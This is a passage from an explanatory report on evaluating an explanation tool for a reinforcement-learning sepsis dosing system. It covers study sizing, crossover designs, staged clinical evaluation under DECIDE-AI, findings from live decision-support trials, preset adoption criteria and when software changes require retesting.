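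The evaluators should therefore score the whole trajectory as well as each step. Two simple measures are the share of patients who never enter a state that the specialists defined in advance as dangerous, and the number of hours spent in such states. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) scored people's predictions of a program's behaviour by the reward the predicted behaviour would earn, which gives some credit to predictions that are nearly right. For treatment decisions, the hospital should base such a score on the specialists' judgements, because a faulty policy may assign high values to its own faulty doses.

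Gyevnar and Towers warn that people can achieve a good final result without any explanation, so trajectory scores need a control group too. Comparing the arms at later steps is risky. If doctors with the tool treat the patient better at hour 0, her lactate may never rise above 5, and they won't meet the planted fault. Only doctors whose patients are already doing badly will meet it. To compare responses to that fault fairly, the evaluators can start some cases at hour 4 with the same history for everyone.

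### How many doctors the study needs

Suppose doctors without the tool catch 80 per cent of unsafe recommendations, close to the 83 per cent in the simulation, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 90 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of unsafe cases needed in each arm is

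n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 ≈ 196

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 comes from the power. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, as if 196 different doctors each judged one. Two decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, because a suspicious doctor will probably reject both doses. The design effect measures how much this increases the number of cases:

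design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of unsafe cases per doctor and ρ is the correlation between one doctor's decisions. With two cases each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.2. The study then needs 196 × 1.2 ≈ 235 cases, or about 118 doctors, in each arm.

| Unsafe cases per doctor | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 196 |
| 2 | 118 |
| 4 | 79 |
| 8 | 59 |
| 20 | 48 |

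Each additional case per doctor helps less than the one before. Even with unlimited cases, the study would need about 40 doctors in each arm, and doctors given too many cases would tire and learn what the faults look like. The correlation is a guess, so the hospital should estimate it in a pilot. If it were 0.4, eight cases per doctor would require 94 doctors in each arm instead of 59.

With two cases per doctor, two arms need 236 doctors, about six times as many as took part in the simulation. All five arms would need 590. If Festor and colleagues had given explanations to only half of their 38 physicians, they would have had about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent. Their published margins of error treat the 76 unsafe trials as independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between each physician's two trials, the interval around the 83 per cent should be about a tenth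 wider, which doesn't change their conclusion.

### Getting more from scarce experts

Few hospitals can recruit 236 intensive-care doctors, so evaluators should choose study arms based on the decision they face. A hospital deciding whether the explanation tool adds protection needs the interactive and recommendation-only arms. It needs a static arm only if it could buy or build a static version, and a no-system arm if it still doubts the recommendations themselves.

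A crossover design further reduces the number of doctors needed. Each doctor works on some cases with the tool and on others without it, so differences between doctors largely cancel out. If each doctor judges four unsafe cases under each condition and the correlation is again 0.2, about 40 doctors in total would be enough. A design with two separate groups would need 118 in total, with each doctor also judging eight unsafe cases. The crossover estimate assumes that the tool helps all doctors by a similar amount, and the hospital should recruit more if the pilot suggests otherwise.

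In a crossover, doctors who discover the lactate fault with the tool will still look for it without the tool, which makes the tool seem less useful. Always testing without the tool first doesn't solve this. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people predicted a simulated car's actions without an explanation and then repeated the same tasks with one, so practice could account for some of any improvement. The hospital should have half the doctors start with the tool and half without it, and use a different policy with different faults in each part.

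The analysis should allow for differences between cases as well as doctors. A mixed-effects model does both:

log-odds of catching the fault = β₀ + β₁ × tool + doctor + case

β₁ is the effect of the tool. The doctor term captures how suspicious each doctor is, and the case term how obvious each fault is. The evaluators can also let the tool's effect vary from case to case, since it may expose one fault and hide another. No model can make up for too few cases, however. If every doctor sees the same two faults, even a thousand doctors can only show that the tool works for those two.

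The hospital also has to show that the tool doesn't make doctors reject many more sound doses. The evaluators should set a margin in advance, such as ten percentage points, and require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase to stay below it. If doctors reject 20 per cent of sound doses with or without the tool, and each doctor judges 12 sound cases, a study with two separate arms needs about 67 doctors per arm for a ten-point margin and 268 per arm for a five-point margin. A crossover with six sound cases under each condition needs about 34 doctors in total for the ten-point margin, so the 40 doctors needed to test for unsafe doses would be enough.

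A claim that two tools are equally good needs a limit on how much better or worse one can be than the other. Kruschel and colleagues expect that even a much larger sample would not substantially change their finding of no difference, because the differences they saw were small. But their published figures imply that the chatbot's true effect on finding errors could be anywhere from about seven points worse to 13 points better. If the hospital wanted to show that the share of unsafe doses caught with a cheap static screen is within ten points of the share caught with an interactive one, and both rates were about 80 per cent, it would need about 336 independent cases per arm, compared with 196 to detect a ten-point rise.

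All these choices should go into a preregistration, a dated public plan that the evaluators file before they collect any data. It should name the main outcome, the arms, the margins, the number of doctors and the rules for excluding anyone. Without a plan, a supplier can report whichever outcome looks best, and outcomes can differ within one study. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, a new summary of how several agents work together improved people's answers, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it.

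Excluding participants can bias the comparison when the arms take different amounts of time. Wijekoon and colleagues rejected 16 people for finishing too quickly and one for taking too long, and another 19 never finished. If impatient doctors quit because a tool is slow, those who remain may be the ones who would have caught the faults anyway. The plan should therefore be to analyze everyone assigned to an arm, except people who never saw a case.

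Evaluators can still add analyses later if they label them as exploratory. He and colleagues stated that their preregistration did not include the language-model chatbot. The chatbot's striking effect on over-reliance is therefore a good reason for another experiment, and a hospital considering such a chatbot should make it a planned arm of its own study.

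## Turning the results into an adoption decision

A good result in the experiment with 40 doctors would show that the tool helps doctors catch planted faults on a screen, but no doctor would yet have used the system's advice to treat a patient. The hospital would still have to decide whether to go further, under what limits, and which results would make it stop.

### What each stage can show

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare the development of medical AI with that of a new drug. Developers first test the software on stored data, then run it silently, then let a few clinicians use it, and finally compare it with usual care in a large trial. The small live study corresponds to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look for harm and practical problems before researchers measure benefit in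 a large trial.

Evaluators need to ask a separate question about the explanation tool at each stage, because a stage that shows a lot about the decision-support system may show very little about the tool.

| Stage | What the hospital can learn about the system | What it can learn about the explanation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Whether old records support the claimed benefit | Whether the explanations match the policy |
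| Simulation | How its advice changes doctors' doses | Whether users catch planted faults |
| Silent running | What it recommends for current patients, with late and missing data | Whether explanations appear in time and stay correct on live data |
| Small supervised use | Practical problems and obvious harm | Who opens it, when and for how long |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Its separate effect, but only if one group gets the system without it |

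During silent running, the system works on live data, but the doctors treating the patient don't see its output, so the explanations can't influence their decisions. Doctors who aren't treating the patient can review the same cases with the tool later that day. In a sequential system, later recommendations also depend on the treatment the doctor chose. If the software recommends a vasopressor at hour 0 and the doctor gives fluid, the recommendation at hour 4 is for a patient whose condition the fluid has already changed. The hospital can therefore collect thousands of single recommendations without observing any patient whose whole treatment followed the system's policy.

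Silent running can still expose unrealistic tests. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, software that writes up medical consultations. One safeguard, meant to resist attempts to push the software outside its purpose, worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect under real conditions, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software. The hospital should likewise compare the faults it planted with the errors that turn up during silent running. If the real errors mostly come from outdated laboratory values, a tool good at exposing a reversed lactate rule may be of little use.

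In small supervised use, doctors see the system's advice and a senior colleague checks each dose before a nurse gives it. This stage is a poor test of fault detection because planting a dangerous dose for a real patient would be unethical and natural faults are rare. Twenty patients with 14 steps each would produce 280 recommendations. If these were dangerous as often as the original AI Clinician's, there would be about six dangerous ones, too few to compare doctors with and without the tool. The simulation therefore remains the main evidence on whether the tool protects patients, even after the system goes live.

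A randomised trial could settle whether the system saves lives, but it would have to be very large. To detect a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent with 80 per cent power, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group, and more if they randomise whole units instead of patients. They would probably have to randomise units, since several doctors treat the same patient over a few days. The explanation tool would contribute less to survival than the whole system does, so detecting its effect would take even more patients. A single hospital can't run such a trial, but it can join one and ask for a group that gets the recommendations without the explanations.

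### What DECIDE-AI asks of early live studies

DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the small live stage, in which the software's advice affects real patients. It came out of two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting, involving 151 experts from 18 countries. It lists 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 sub-items, and ten items that apply to most studies. It concentrates on whether the system is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need.

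*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, a review of how well studies follow the guideline, reproduces the checklist. Under the checklist, researchers should describe the medical problem, current practice, the intended patients and users, and where the software fits into care. For the sepsis system, that means stating whether nurses or doctors act on the advice, and whether the software covers patients already in severe shock. The checklist also suggests that the abstract include the main safety outcomes and the human factors studied.

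Vasey and colleagues also expect early studies to address software changes during the study, subgroups chosen in advance and users' learning curves. They note that published reports have often left out who the users were, how researchers selected them and what training they got. These details matter to a hospital that wants to apply the results to its own night staff.

Researchers could follow every item in DECIDE-AI without mentioning whether a system's explanations helped anyone. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, a trade report, explains that the experts considered an item on whether users can interpret the output but left it out because a system may have clinical value without being interpretable. They also left out trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. Both decisions are reasonable for a guideline on whole systems, but for explanation tools the hospital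 should also require researchers to report how often users opened an explanation, which ones they opened, what they did next, and how many unsafe recommendations they accepted with an explanation displayed.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard, so even a study of a dangerous system complies with it if the report is complete. A supplier that advertises a "DECIDE-AI study" is therefore promising only a full account, whatever the result. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review from October 2026, explains that two related guidelines apply to the later trial. SPIRIT-AI covers its protocol and CONSORT-AI its final report, including the skills users need and an analysis of errors. The review recommends documenting how clinicians review and override advice from the start, before the predictions have proved accurate.

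### What live studies have found

A reinforcement-learning system for insulin dosing has gone through most of these stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They compared its doses with those of 15 physicians on past cases, let specialists use it at the bedside for 20 patients, and then ran a five-day trial with 16 patients.

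During the trial, average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and the patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, so it might have fallen with any competent doctor. A study of this size is meant to test whether the system can work on a ward without obvious harm, and in these 16 patients it did.

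The study by Wang and colleagues provides almost no evidence about explanations. Physicians adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations and rated the interface 4.57 out of 5 for being understandable. Wang and colleagues interpret the high adoption rate as confidence in the dosing, and a rise in adoption during the earlier bedside study as growing trust. But adoption would also have risen if physicians had stopped checking the recommendations.

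Doctors may also stop using a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in an emergency department. The study, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the software. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor opened the software also fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour on duty. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 12 per cent chance six hours later.

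Yesil blames fatigue. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if the department got busier later in the shift or if doctors had already made their main decisions by then. Doctors were more likely to use the software for radiology consultations, so they had not rejected it outright. Whatever the cause, the average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

For the sepsis tool, falling use would remove much of a benefit measured in a simulation where everyone has the tool open. If the tool helps doctors reject 12 more unsafe doses in every 100, but they open it for only 30 per cent of recommendations, the gain shrinks to fewer than four in 100. The loss could be smaller if doctors open the tool mainly when a dose looks odd, or larger if they skip it mainly at night. The hospital should therefore log use by hour of shift and continue the study until the novelty wears off.

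A larger trial from Kenya shows that better decisions on paper may not lead to measurably healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Half had software, run on the language model GPT-4o, that read their notes during the consultation and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The software did not explain another system's policy, so the trial is relevant to the sepsis case only as an example of how decision support performs in practice.

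Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With the software, the odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74 per cent higher, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71 per cent higher. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the software group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the software, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in failures and leaves a modest benefit possible.

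Several things could explain the gap between the two results. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a benefit hard to detect. Most primary-care patients also recover regardless of what the clinician writes down. And the experts judged records, which a language model can improve more easily than it can improve care. The trial found no reliable difference in correct antibiotic use or in treatment for high blood pressure, although those comparisons included few patients.

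Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert. The experts considered 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent, and the experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 per cent. Good advice evidently doesn't ensure a good response, and a hospital that measured only the quality of the software's output would have missed the problem.

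### Setting the criteria before the results arrive

A pass mark should be based on the number of patients affected. Suppose the hospital treats 300 patients with sepsis a year and the system makes 14 recommendations for each, or 4,200 in total. If 2 per cent are unsafe, doctors will see 84 unsafe doses a year. Doctors who reject 78 per cent of them would accept about 18. If a tool raised the rejection rate to 90 per cent, they would accept about eight, so the tool would prevent about ten unsafe doses a year, as long as doctors used it every time.

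The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the tool makes doctors reject sound doses two percentage points more often, they will reject about 80 more of them a year. At the ten-point margin used to size the study, they would reject about 410 more, or roughly 40 for every dangerous dose avoided. The managers may decide that this is too many and ask for a five-point margin, which needs a much larger study, so they should agree on the margin before recruitment begins.

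The MHRA similarly found in its Phase 2 programme that statistically significant changes often differed from clinically important ones. The criteria for the sepsis tool should therefore require a gain that is both unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter. Each criterion also needs an action that follows automatically if the tool fails it. Repair is appropriate when the supplier can fix the fault without changing what the tool does, restriction when the tool works only for some users or patients, and rejection when it fails at the main thing the hospital wanted it for.

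All the results and thresholds in this table are invented. The doctors' results come from a crossover experiment in which 40 doctors, half of them still in training, each judged four unsafe and six sound doses with the tool and the same number of each without it.

| Who | Result | Threshold set beforehand | Met? | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors | Rejected 90% of unsafe doses with the tool and 78% without: a gain of 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19) | Gain of at least 10 points, with the whole interval above zero | Yes | Reject the tool |
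| All doctors | Rejected 2 points more of the sound doses with the tool (interval −5 to 9) | Whole interval below 10 points | Yes | Repair the warnings and retest |
| Doctors in training | Rejected 66 of 80 unsafe doses with the tool (83%) | At least 85% | No | Restrict use to shifts with a senior doctor present |
| Nurses | Called a doctor about 44 of 48 dangerous jumps in dose and 10 of 72 routine changes | At least 90% of dangerous jumps and at most 20% of routine changes | Yes | Repair the dose display and retest |
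| Relatives | 11 of 20 could say who chose the dose and give one reason | At least 16 of 20 | No | Repair the text, and have staff explain in person until it passes |
| Managers | 5 of 6, working alone, found the patient group affected by a planted fault | At least 5 of 6 | Yes | Repair the overview and delay the contract |
| Supplier's developers | Traced the planted fault and predicted the effect of a repair on 19 of 20 recommendations | Cause found, and at least 18 of 20 predictions correct | Yes | Reject the system, because the supplier can't maintain it safely |
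| Outside assessor | Found both false claims planted in the supplier's file | Both | Yes | Repair the file and use a new assessor |

These results justify moving to supervised use on shifts with a senior doctor present, while the supplier rewrites the text for relatives, but they don't justify adoption across the hospital. Doctors in training missed their threshold by only two doses, which could easily be chance. If the hospital lowers the threshold now, though, it will have no grounds for refusing to do so the next time a result falls just short. It can instead test more doctors in training on new cases, with the original threshold.

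Averaging all the rows would be a mistake, because success with relatives can't make up for doctors who accept dangerous doses. A good result for the tool also isn't enough to justify adopting the system, which has to meet separate criteria for the policy, such as the minimum effective sample size from the data checks.

The next stage, supervised use, needs its own thresholds. The hospital could require doctors to open an explanation for at least 70 per cent of recommendations that would change the current dose, including in the last four hours of a shift. It should also name the events that would end the study immediately, such as harm to a patient from a dose that the senior doctor failed to stop.

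### When the tool's popularity and its usefulness part ways

Suppose a different tool had produced these invented results. Of the 40 doctors, 36 would recommend it to a colleague, and they rated its usefulness 4.4 out of 5 on average. They rejected 71 per cent of unsafe doses with the tool, compared with 78 per cent without it. The interval for the difference runs from 16 points worse to two points better, so the tool may have done no harm, but the interval excludes the ten-point gain the hospital asked for.

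Under the criteria, the hospital rejects the tool, even though the supplier will point to the ratings and some of the doctors may agree with the supplier. The hospital may be able to find out from the logs what went wrong. Perhaps a summary gave three good reasons for each dose, and doctors who had read it no longer opened the lactate history. If the supplier removes the summary, the hospital should test the new version with other doctors and other faults. In the meantime, it can't simply adopt the system without the explanations. Doctors without the tool still accepted 22 per cent of the unsafe doses, and the hospital would have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

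Suppose the tool in the table passes every test, and the managers then use it to examine the supplier's real policy, with no planted fault. They ask for the policy's recommendations by severity of illness and find that the vasopressor dose falls in the sickest patients. An analyst enters 50 of those patients' states directly into the policy and gets the same doses the tool reported. Three specialists, working separately, consider 41 of the 50 doses dangerously low. The records contain too few comparable patients to provide evidence that the specialists are wrong.

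The hospital should reject the system, or restrict it if the supplier can reliably block its advice for these patients. It should record the explanation tool as a success, because the tool let managers find a dangerous pattern before any patient received such a dose.

This outcome creates a conflict of interest when one company sells both products, because its own tool has lost it the sale. The supplier therefore shouldn't run the evaluation or choose which patient groups the managers can inspect. The hospital could also pay for the evaluation separately from the licence, so that nobody needs a favourable result to get paid. If the supplier later offers a new policy with the same tool, the good results with the old policy don't automatically apply to the new one.

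### When a change requires a new test

Suppliers retrain policies, redesign screens and extend their products to new patients, so the version on the ward will soon differ from the version the hospital tested. Regulators are trying to manage this with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer lists future changes, their limits and how it will check them. Changes within the plan don't need a full new assessment. The MHRA supports the idea, but the plans are not yet a formal part of UK device law.

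In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on where the limits should lie. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates from industry, the health service, regulation and research, and does not set out official policy. The delegates thought that the importance of a technical change depends on how it affects patients and the people using the software, and that the size of the change is a poor guide.

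**A changed policy.** Delegates thought that more training data from an already validated population might not count as a significant change. That would be too lenient for a sepsis policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found that even retraining on the same records can change most of the recommendations. After every retraining, the hospital should run the old and new policies on the same stored patient states and have specialists review the recommendations that differ. It should also repeat the faithfulness checks, which take an analyst a few days. If the explanations for familiar cases have changed, or the new policy treats a group of patients differently, the hospital also needs to repeat the test with planted faults.

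**A changed population.** Delegates agreed that moving from adults to children would probably require a new assessment. Less obvious changes can matter as much. If the hospital starts using the system after heart surgery, low blood pressure may have other causes, and the past patients behind each recommendation may no longer be comparable. The hospital then has to repeat the data checks for the new group and test the explanation tool with the doctors who treat those patients.

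**A changed interface.** A new screen can change how doctors act on the policy's doses, even though the doses stay the same. One of the delegates' examples was a shifted decimal point, which could mean a tenfold error in a vasopressor dose. After an interface change, the hospital can skip the data checks on the policy, but it should test the new screen with doctors who haven't seen the cases. If the supplier replaces a chart with a paragraph from a language model, the analyst must also check the new explanations against the policy.

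Updates that look unimportant individually can add up. If each of five updates alters 3 per cent of recommendations, up to 15 per cent could differ from the tested version. The delegates wanted manufacturers to track this cumulative effect. The hospital can track it by comparing each update with the version it last tested on users, and can repeat the user test once the difference passes a limit set in the contract.

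The way people use the tool will change even if the supplier never updates it. The MHRA found that people may check less carefully as they get used to accurate software, so a manufacturer can't treat human oversight as a fixed safeguard. Workshop participants suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer corrections, but both signals are ambiguous because a doctor who has learned the tool also works faster. A better check is to repeat the planted-fault test in simulation every six months, with staff who use the system daily and faults they haven't seen before. If the rejection rate has dropped from 90 to 75 per cent, the safeguard has weakened, regardless of review times.

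A planned reduction in oversight also needs its own test. A supplier might propose that nurses act on small dose changes without a doctor's confirmation once the system has run well for a year. Doctors would have been checking the system during that year, so the results can't show how safe it would be without those checks.

The hospital and supplier should agree on what would make the hospital return to an earlier version or switch the system off. Delegates at an MHRA workshop warned that it can be difficult to stop using AI because staffing and routines adapt to it. Doctors who trained with the system may have little practice choosing a vasopressor dose without it. The hospital can maintain that skill by having doctors regularly choose a dose before they see the recommendation, which also lets it track how much the recommendation changes their decisions.
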